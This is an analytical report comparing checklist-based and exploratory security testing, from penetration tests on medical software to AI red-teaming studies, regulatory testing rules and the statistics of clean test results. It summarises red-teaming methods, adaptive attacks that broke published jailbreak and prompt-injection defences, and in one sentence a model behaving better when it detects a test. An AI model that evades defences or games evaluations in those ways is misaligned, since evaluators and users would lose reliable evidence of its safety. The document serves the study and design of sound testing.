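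The critics' best evidence comes from the findings on logging. In the earlier studies, 58 of the 137 test cases (42%) checked whether a system kept proper records of what users did. For OpenMRS, only 5 of the 131 did, because the part of OWASP's standard that the researchers used has just two requirements on logging. The written tests found three logging flaws in OpenMRS and the explorers found nine. Elder and colleagues suggest that the different test cases help to explain why the earlier studies found more logging flaws, which would mean that the people who wrote the lists partly determined what systematic testing found.

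Comparing the hourly rates for all four systems shows another difference.

| Flaws per hour | OpenEMR | Tolven | PatientOS | OpenMRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 2.22 |
| Dynamic | 71.00 | 22.00 | – | 0.55 |
| Static | 32.40 | 2.78 | 11.15 | 1.17 |

Systematic testing found between 0.55 and 0.94 flaws per hour on every system, even though the testers and lists differed. Exploration found between 0 and 2.22. A client who pays for a written procedure can therefore expect a modest but fairly predictable result, while the results of exploration depend more on the tester and the target. Four systems are too few to establish this as a rule, but the pattern is worth checking.

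The sharp drop in the dynamic tools' rate is probably due to a difference in how flaws were counted. Elder and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies counted each alert as a flaw. On OpenMRS, the dynamic tools produced 787 correct alerts from 23 flaws.

### Instructions for AI red-teamers

When an instruction names the harms an AI red-teamer should look for, it works like a short checklist. Before running the simulation of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier works on AI red-teaming, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones. They compared what the organisers had asked for but did not compare the attackers' findings.

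The instructions varied in 13 ways, including length, how narrowly they defined the subject, and whether they gave examples. One exercise asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and time limits from 30 minutes to two weeks. Two teams could test the same system for the same kind of harm with instructions that had almost nothing in common.

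The simulation tested the effect of narrowing an instruction. The broadest version named only a kind of harm, such as physical harm. The middle version named a type of that harm, such as loss of life, and the narrowest added one specific danger. The table shows how often attacks succeeded across the five target models.

| Kind of harm | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
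| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Attacks succeeded less often with the narrowest instructions for harm to autonomy and physical harm, but not for psychological harm. The drop was sometimes large. Against Mistral-7B v0.1, an older model, attacks on autonomy succeeded 23.8% of the time with the broad instruction and 9.7% with the narrow one.

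Instruction length also seemed to matter. Attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time with short instructions, 14.9% with medium ones and 19.2% with long ones. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it useful context, while medium ones restrict it without helping enough. But they sorted the instructions by length only after generating them, so other differences between the texts could explain the pattern.

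These results show that instructions steer an attacker, but not whether they narrow what it finds, because a success rate doesn't measure how many different harms the attacker found. An attacker with a broad brief may succeed more often because it drifts towards easy requests, which is the crowding that lists are meant to prevent. A developer may learn more about how its model handles ricin from an attacker that asks only about ricin, even if nearly every attempt fails, than from a broad search that never mentions it. To test the critics' argument, researchers would need to count the distinct failures that each instruction produced.

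The study also used only one model as its scorer. Together, all the factors in its statistical model, including the choice of target, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. Feffer and colleagues' argument that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed" is stronger, because it holds whatever the size of the effect. They recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them along the 13 dimensions when the full text would be dangerous to release.

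### STAR and the spread of attacks

Google researchers had earlier tried to widen coverage with instructions. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave 225 testers instructions that a program assembled at random from a set of options. Each instruction specified a rule to make the model break, how aggressive to be, and a use to imitate, such as searching for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instruction also named a demographic group. The testers chose their own topics and how to conduct the conversations, which averaged about 16 turns. They produced 8,360 conversations in January 2024.

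The researchers compared STAR with two more open-ended exercises, one by Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacker conference. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each, along with real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Software placed conversations with similar content close together on a map and divided the map into 20 clusters, which reviewers labelled by subject.

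Weidinger and colleagues concluded that STAR gave them more control over the subjects of attacks without making the attacks more clustered. The control is clear because STAR's most common subjects were gender bias, racism and medicine, as the instructions intended. In the open-ended exercises, attacks clustered around subjects that the organisers had not singled out. Anthropic's testers often sought help with malicious acts, and those at DEF CON often sought personal data.

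The published counts give less support to the idea that STAR had broader coverage. The table shows the share of each collection that fell into its three largest clusters.

| Collection | Conversations in the three largest clusters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | 2,222 of 3,976 | 56% |
| Anthropic | 1,974 of 3,767 | 52% |
| DEF CON | 1,652 of 3,883 | 43% |

By this measure, STAR was slightly more concentrated than Anthropic's exercise and clearly more so than DEF CON's. Subjects that were not on STAR's list received little coverage. STAR had 10 conversations in the cluster on passwords and account security, compared with DEF CON's 476, and 1 in the cluster on mathematics, compared with DEF CON's 359. STAR's organisers wanted to test other subjects, so its results are not a general survey of the model.

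STAR's structure helped within the subjects it did cover. It spread attacks fairly evenly across combinations of race and gender, except for a few where the organisers couldn't recruit enough people. Overall, the model was no more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about one race or gender than another, but it was more likely to do so about some combinations, including some groups of non-white women. Testers who chose their own targets might not have produced enough conversations about each combination to reveal this.

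Neither approach matched users' complaints very well. Two clusters, one about advice and recommendations and one about software and images, held 44% of the flagged conversations, but only 1.3% of those from STAR and less than 1% of those from each open-ended exercise. The testing approach doesn't explain all of this gap. STAR's testers could not upload files, for example, and a disappointing recommendation may do no serious harm. The map may also have separated conversations by style as well as subject. Still, the comparison suggests that free exploration doesn't automatically lead testers to the failures users encounter.

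The three exercises also differed in their models, dates, testers and aims, and nobody randomly assigned testers to structured or open instructions. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under such specific instructions. They suggest giving specialists the instructions as starting points instead of strict requirements.

### Defences that passed fixed tests

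A fixed list of attacks is also easier to defend against than a person, because developers can prepare for what is on it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had reported attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

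The original tests measured resistance to particular attacks, which readers could easily mistake for resistance to attackers. In the adaptive tests, experts set out to break each defence, so their success rates don't predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. But the results do show that a low attack success rate on a fixed list is weak evidence of security against someone who can adapt to the defence.

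Companies' own safety policies also concentrate on known dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Most policies covered two to four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. One group of criteria measured whether a company committed to finding risks outside its existing categories, for example through open-ended red-teaming. No company scored above 10% on this group, which means a policy barely mentions the subject.

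NVIDIA's policy says the company may test for "emerging risks", but describes no process for discovering new kinds of risk. NVIDIA also backs garak, but running more of its probes would not provide such a process, because each probe tests for a type of failure that somebody has already identified.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised in these policies, not what they did. They did not count research papers, such as one from 2022 in which Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, because the work might have been a one-off experiment. A company with a low score may therefore still do open-ended red-teaming, but outsiders can't hold it to doing so.

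### Combining listed and free testing

By a rough calculation from the OpenMRS results, adding exploration to the written tests would have found 161 more flaws, while adding the written tests to exploration would have found 13 more. Exploration took many more hours, so these figures don't show how to divide a budget. But a team that ran only the written tests would have missed most of the severe flaws that manual testing found.

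The 13 extra flaws are still worth finding, and a list also gives the client a record of what the testers checked, including areas where they found nothing. Testers who explore without a list rarely leave such a record unless someone asks for it. Lists also suit tests that developers must repeat after every change. The categories must be specific enough to guide a tester, but some of NIST's apparently were too vague for this at the CAMLIS exercise.

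STAR suggests a way to combine the two within a single task. The organiser assigns the area, so that testers don't all choose the same one, and the testers decide how to attack it. This can't reveal an area that the organiser left out, so some testers also need time with no assigned subject, and a rule that they report failures that don't fit any category. Organisers can then add what these testers find to the next version of the list.

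Adding a different technique may also be more productive than extending a checklist. The static tools found 822 flaws in OpenMRS that the other techniques missed. Most were minor, but running more test cases through the web pages, however many, would have found few of them. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be examining its permissions and logs as well as sending it more prompts.

The evidence is less clear on whether testers should use the checklist before they explore. Austin had testers explore first, so that the other techniques would not influence where they looked, and they found at most 0.40 flaws per hour. The students who explored OpenMRS after months of structured work on it found 2.22 per hour. They may have learned from the checklist how the software worked and what a flaw looked like, but the systems, testers and counting rules also differed.

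A team with several testers can have some explore before they see the checklist and others explore after. Researchers could turn this into an experiment by giving every tester the same number of hours, assigning the order at random, and counting the distinct flaws each group finds.

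## Testing that rules require, from payment cards to AI laws

Some clients order a test to learn about their weaknesses, and others because a rule requires it. Rule-makers can prescribe a method, demand a qualified tester or require only that a test takes place, and their choice affects which tests clients buy. Penetration testing offers two precedents, the payment card industry, which left most decisions to the buyer, and European bank supervisors, who made many of them themselves.

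### Penetration tests under the payment card standard

Businesses that handle card data must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies enforce through contracts. The PCI Security Standards Council, which those companies founded, maintains the standard. Its *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2024) requires penetration tests from both outside and inside a business's network at least every 12 months and after any significant change. The business must fix exploitable flaws according to the risk they pose, then have the test repeated to confirm the fixes.

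Under PCI DSS, the business writes its own testing methodology. The methodology must draw on "industry-accepted" approaches, such as OSSTMM or OWASP's, and cover both applications and networks, including the entire boundary of the systems that hold card data. The standard therefore sets minimum coverage but doesn't prescribe the steps.

The tester may be an employee or an outsider, but must be qualified and independent. The Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) explains that independent testers are organisationally separate from the people who manage the target systems. It lists certificates that may indicate skill, but requires none. According to GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing*, the assessor who checks compliance asks about the tester's certificates, experience, methodology and tools, then tries to judge how well the tester understands the work. GuidePoint sells security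 services, so it benefits when buyers take this requirement seriously.

PCI DSS also requires scans every three months, and a company the Council has approved must run the external ones. The Council's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024) compares a scan to turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, and a penetration test to trying to pick the lock. A business can pass or fail a scan, but the Council does not see a penetration test that way. The best outcome of a penetration test is a list of flaws the business didn't know about, and a test that finds nothing usually reflects badly on the tester.

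### What a buyer who needs only a report will pay for

An assessor checks the penetration test by examining documents and interviewing staff, not by repeating the attack. Suppose two firms offer a merchant reports that the assessor would accept. One charges $3,000 for a test that relies mostly on automated tools, and the other charges $15,000 for two weeks of manual work. The better test would cut the chance of a breach that year by two percentage points, and a breach would do $1 million of damage. Its extra benefit is

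0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000

which is more than the extra $12,000 it costs. But if half the damage would fall on banks and cardholders, the better test is worth only $10,000 to the merchant, who will choose the cheap one. A thorough tester may also leave the merchant with more flaws to repair and retest. Some British clients had a similar reason to narrow the scope of their CHECK tests, as Knowles and colleagues heard.

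Even a merchant who wanted the better test might not recognise it. Thorough firms then struggle to charge for their extra work, and some will stop doing it.

There is little public evidence on how often this happens. Two cases are the scan that prompted Nickerson to start PTES and the Nessus output that a British client complained about, but Nickerson sold penetration tests, and neither case concerned card payments in particular. Prices add little evidence because the employer in the freelancer experiment said a normal test costs anywhere from $1,000 to more than $100,000, so two services with the same name may involve very different amounts of work.

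The Council's guidance is better evidence that the problem has lasted, because the Council does not sell tests. It distinguished penetration tests from vulnerability assessments in *Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing* (2008). In 2015 it acknowledged that the difference "still causes confusion within the industry" and published a table comparing the two. A scan typically takes seconds or minutes for each machine, while a penetration test may last days or weeks. In the current standard, the Council warns that a test is inadequate if the tester only tries to exploit what a scan has found. The Cloud Security Alliance also described a years-long debate over how to conduct a penetration test for PCI DSS. None of this shows what share of tests were really scans, or whether buyers were confused or just wanted the cheapest report.

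Approving the supplier does not guarantee quality either, as the poor results of the certified card-payment scanners in the 2020 experiment showed.

### Threat-led testing of banks

In 2018 the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU, a framework for "threat-led" tests of financial firms. Specialists first study who might attack a particular bank and how. A red team then imitates those attackers against the bank's live systems. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, so the test also shows whether the bank's defenders notice an intruder. Afterwards the red team and the defenders review the test together, and the bank writes a repair plan.

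The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by their supervisors to run such tests, normally at least once every three years. Supervisors approve the scope, so a bank can't quietly leave out its weakest system. Under the detailed rules, the active attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and outside testers need references, insurance and a team leader with at least five years' experience. The most important banks must always hire outside testers, while other firms may use their own staff but must hire outsiders for every third test.

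DORA tries to ensure that testers put in enough effort by setting requirements for the length of the test and the testers' experience, and by having a supervisor see the results. This rules out most of the ways a merchant can save money under PCI DSS, but it is too expensive to require of every small firm. DORA does not prescribe a list of attacks, so two red teams working from different intelligence would attack differently and probably report different flaws. It is also unclear how many more flaws a threat-led test finds than an ordinary test with the same budget.

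### What AI rules required by December 2026

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and conduct and document adversarial testing. The article does not specify a number of attacks, a pass mark or qualifications for testers.

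A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail for companies that use it to show compliance. It lists red-teaming as one of several possible methods, alongside question sets and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It calls for independent outside evaluators with expertise in the risk and experience testing models. A company may do without them if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find anyone qualified.

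China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is much more specific. It lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 20 for each risk and 50 for some. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the replies must be acceptable. Separate tests check that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it guides the assessment that providers submit when they register a public service. Providers may test their own models.

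Fixed numbers make results easier to check, but a model can have a serious weakness and still get a high overall pass rate. If 20 of the 2,000 questions in a bank cover one risk, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 10 of them. A model could fail all 10 and lose only one percentage point.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires testing but does not prescribe a method. Developers are required ("shall") to test every model or system they release as part of a security assessment, and organisations that deploy it are required to test it beforehand. The standard only recommends ("should") that both use independent testers with relevant skills. A company could therefore meet the testing requirement with its own staff and a method it chose itself. Because the standard is about security, it gives little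 guidance on content harms.

Illinois requires a different kind of check, an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they have complied with the Act, which includes publishing and following their own framework for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor could confirm all of this from records and interviews, without sending the model any prompts. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the corresponding laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

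The Illinois rules on auditors are stricter than those on methods. Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, so a demanding auditor may lose business.

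The newest commitments come from the White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The companies may choose their auditors before agreeing what the auditors should check. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reported no penalty for missing the deadline. The White House was considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

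| Rule | Method | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Minimum coverage; the buyer writes the procedure | Qualified and independent; no certificate required |
| DORA's threat-led tests | Stages and minimum length fixed; attacks chosen for each firm | Detailed requirements for experience, references and insurance |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing required, details left open | Not fixed in the article; the code calls for qualified outsiders |
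| ETSI EN 304 223 | Testing required, method left open | Independent, skilled testers recommended |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Risks, minimum numbers of questions and pass rates fixed | The provider or an outside assessor |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit of compliance; the auditor chooses and reports the method | Competent auditor with no financial interest |
| White House accord | Left open when the companies agreed to hire auditors | Outside auditor, apparently with no set qualifications |

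Of these rule-makers, only China sets both the size of a test for AI models and the score needed to pass. The other AI rule-makers may have had good reason not to, since the ISO specification on AI red-teaming is still a draft, but companies under their rules still have to decide how much testing is enough.

### What a clean result can certify

A test is clean if the scorer finds no harmful replies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Suppose a regulator doesn't know whether a model gives a harmful reply to 1 prompt in 100 or to 1 in 200. The regulator sends it 138 prompts and sees no harm. The chance of that result is

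riskier model: 0.99^138 ≈ 25%

safer model: 0.995^138 ≈ 50%

The safer model, which still does harm once in every 200 prompts, is twice as likely as the other to produce a clean result. A clean result therefore doubles the odds that the tested model is the safer one. A regulator who began by thinking the two equally likely would now put that chance at two in three.

The same approach works poorly for rarer harms. Suppose a regulator is trying to tell whether a model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. On a test of that size, a model with the higher rate would produce a clean result 59% of the time, and one with the lower rate 77% of the time. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds that the model has the higher rate by 0.77. A regulator who began by thinking the higher rate was 50% likely would still think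 it about 44% likely.

For a harm rate p and n prompts, the general formula for this factor is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Kaur uses it to work out how many clean prompts a tester needs to shift the odds towards the safer model by a given amount.

| Harm rate of the riskier model | To double the odds | To multiply them by 10 | To multiply them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
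| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The last column would suit a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. By this measure, a test of 1,000 prompts is large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones. China requires a minimum of only 20 questions for some risks. A model that failed 1% of questions on one of those risks would have an 82% chance of passing all 20.

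The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, so that one safe reply does not make the next more likely. Test prompts often break this assumption because their authors write many versions of the same request. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be worth only about 274 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean result weaker evidence.

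A poor scorer also weakens the evidence from a clean test. If the scorer misses half of all harmful replies, a model that does harm once in 100 prompts will appear to do so once in 200. A tester then needs about 277 clean prompts, instead of 138, to double the odds.

Test prompts also have to resemble those the model will receive in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public collection with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The collections can still be useful, because real attackers may write similar prompts, but a clean result is little evidence of how a model will handle kinds of requests that nobody tested.

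Skilled attackers can reduce the need for huge numbers of prompts. For example, an expert campaign might break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If that campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were, about the same drop as 4,400 clean prompts would give at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the expert bases each attempt on the last.

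Kaur chose those percentages only as an illustration. To measure the first one, a company would have to run the same campaign against a model it knew to be unsafe, and Kaur found that companies almost never report such a figure. If the campaign would break nearly every model, safe or unsafe, its high success rate would barely help distinguish one kind from the other. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would weaken the evidence further.

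This reasoning also supports the PCI Council's suspicion of penetration tests that find nothing. Finding nothing is reassuring only if the tester would probably have broken into a weaker system, and a buyer who chose the cheapest tester has little reason to believe that.

### Is AI red-teaming becoming a commodity?

Parts of AI red-teaming are already close to being a commodity, a service whose buyers treat suppliers as interchangeable and choose by price. Anyone can run garak for free, and the scans in the study by Erez and colleagues cost about $14 each. A supplier can map the results to OWASP's list and produce a report much like a competitor's. A client who wants only proof of testing has little reason to pay for more under a rule such as ETSI's, which does not prescribe a method.

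There is still a good case for cheap tests. At $14 a scan, a company could test its chatbot every week for about $730 a year, less than the price of almost any penetration test. Many small companies would otherwise do no testing. A few hundred independent prompts and a reliable scorer can provide real evidence about common failures, which affect the most users. The scans in that study sent at most 100 prompts for each kind of attack, too few to double the odds at a harm rate of 1 in 100. Adding more would cost little.

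Routine tests also suit systems that change often, because an expert's report from January may no longer describe a model retrained in March. ETSI (2026) made this argument when it launched a specification for automated, continuous assessment, stating that audits at a single point in time were "no longer sufficient". The PCI standard already requires a new test after a significant change, and ETSI recommends the same for major updates to AI systems. Few companies could afford to follow that advice without cheap automated tests. Automating the familiar attacks would also give experts more time to try new ones.

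A cheap test does harm when a buyer treats it as evidence about something it can't measure. A clean scan may be good evidence that a shop's AI assistant rarely insults customers, but it is very weak evidence that an advanced model will not help someone make a biological weapon. Checking for that risk calls for something closer to threat-led testing, with experts who have enough time and access, and with someone other than the developer approving the scope. The EU's code moves toward this by calling for qualified outsiders, but its exemptions let companies avoid them.

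So far, routine scans of ordinary applications seem to be turning into a commodity, while tests of the most advanced models still depend on a small number of specialists. Rules could push these specialist tests in the same direction if regulators accept any report with the right headings. Regulators could make this less likely by requiring companies to publish the number of independent trials, the scorer's error rates and the result of the same test on a model known to be unsafe.

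Illinois will provide some evidence on how auditors respond. From 2028, each auditor's report must describe the auditor's methods and the information it reviewed, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Outsiders can then compare how much work different auditors did, unless developers redact those parts.
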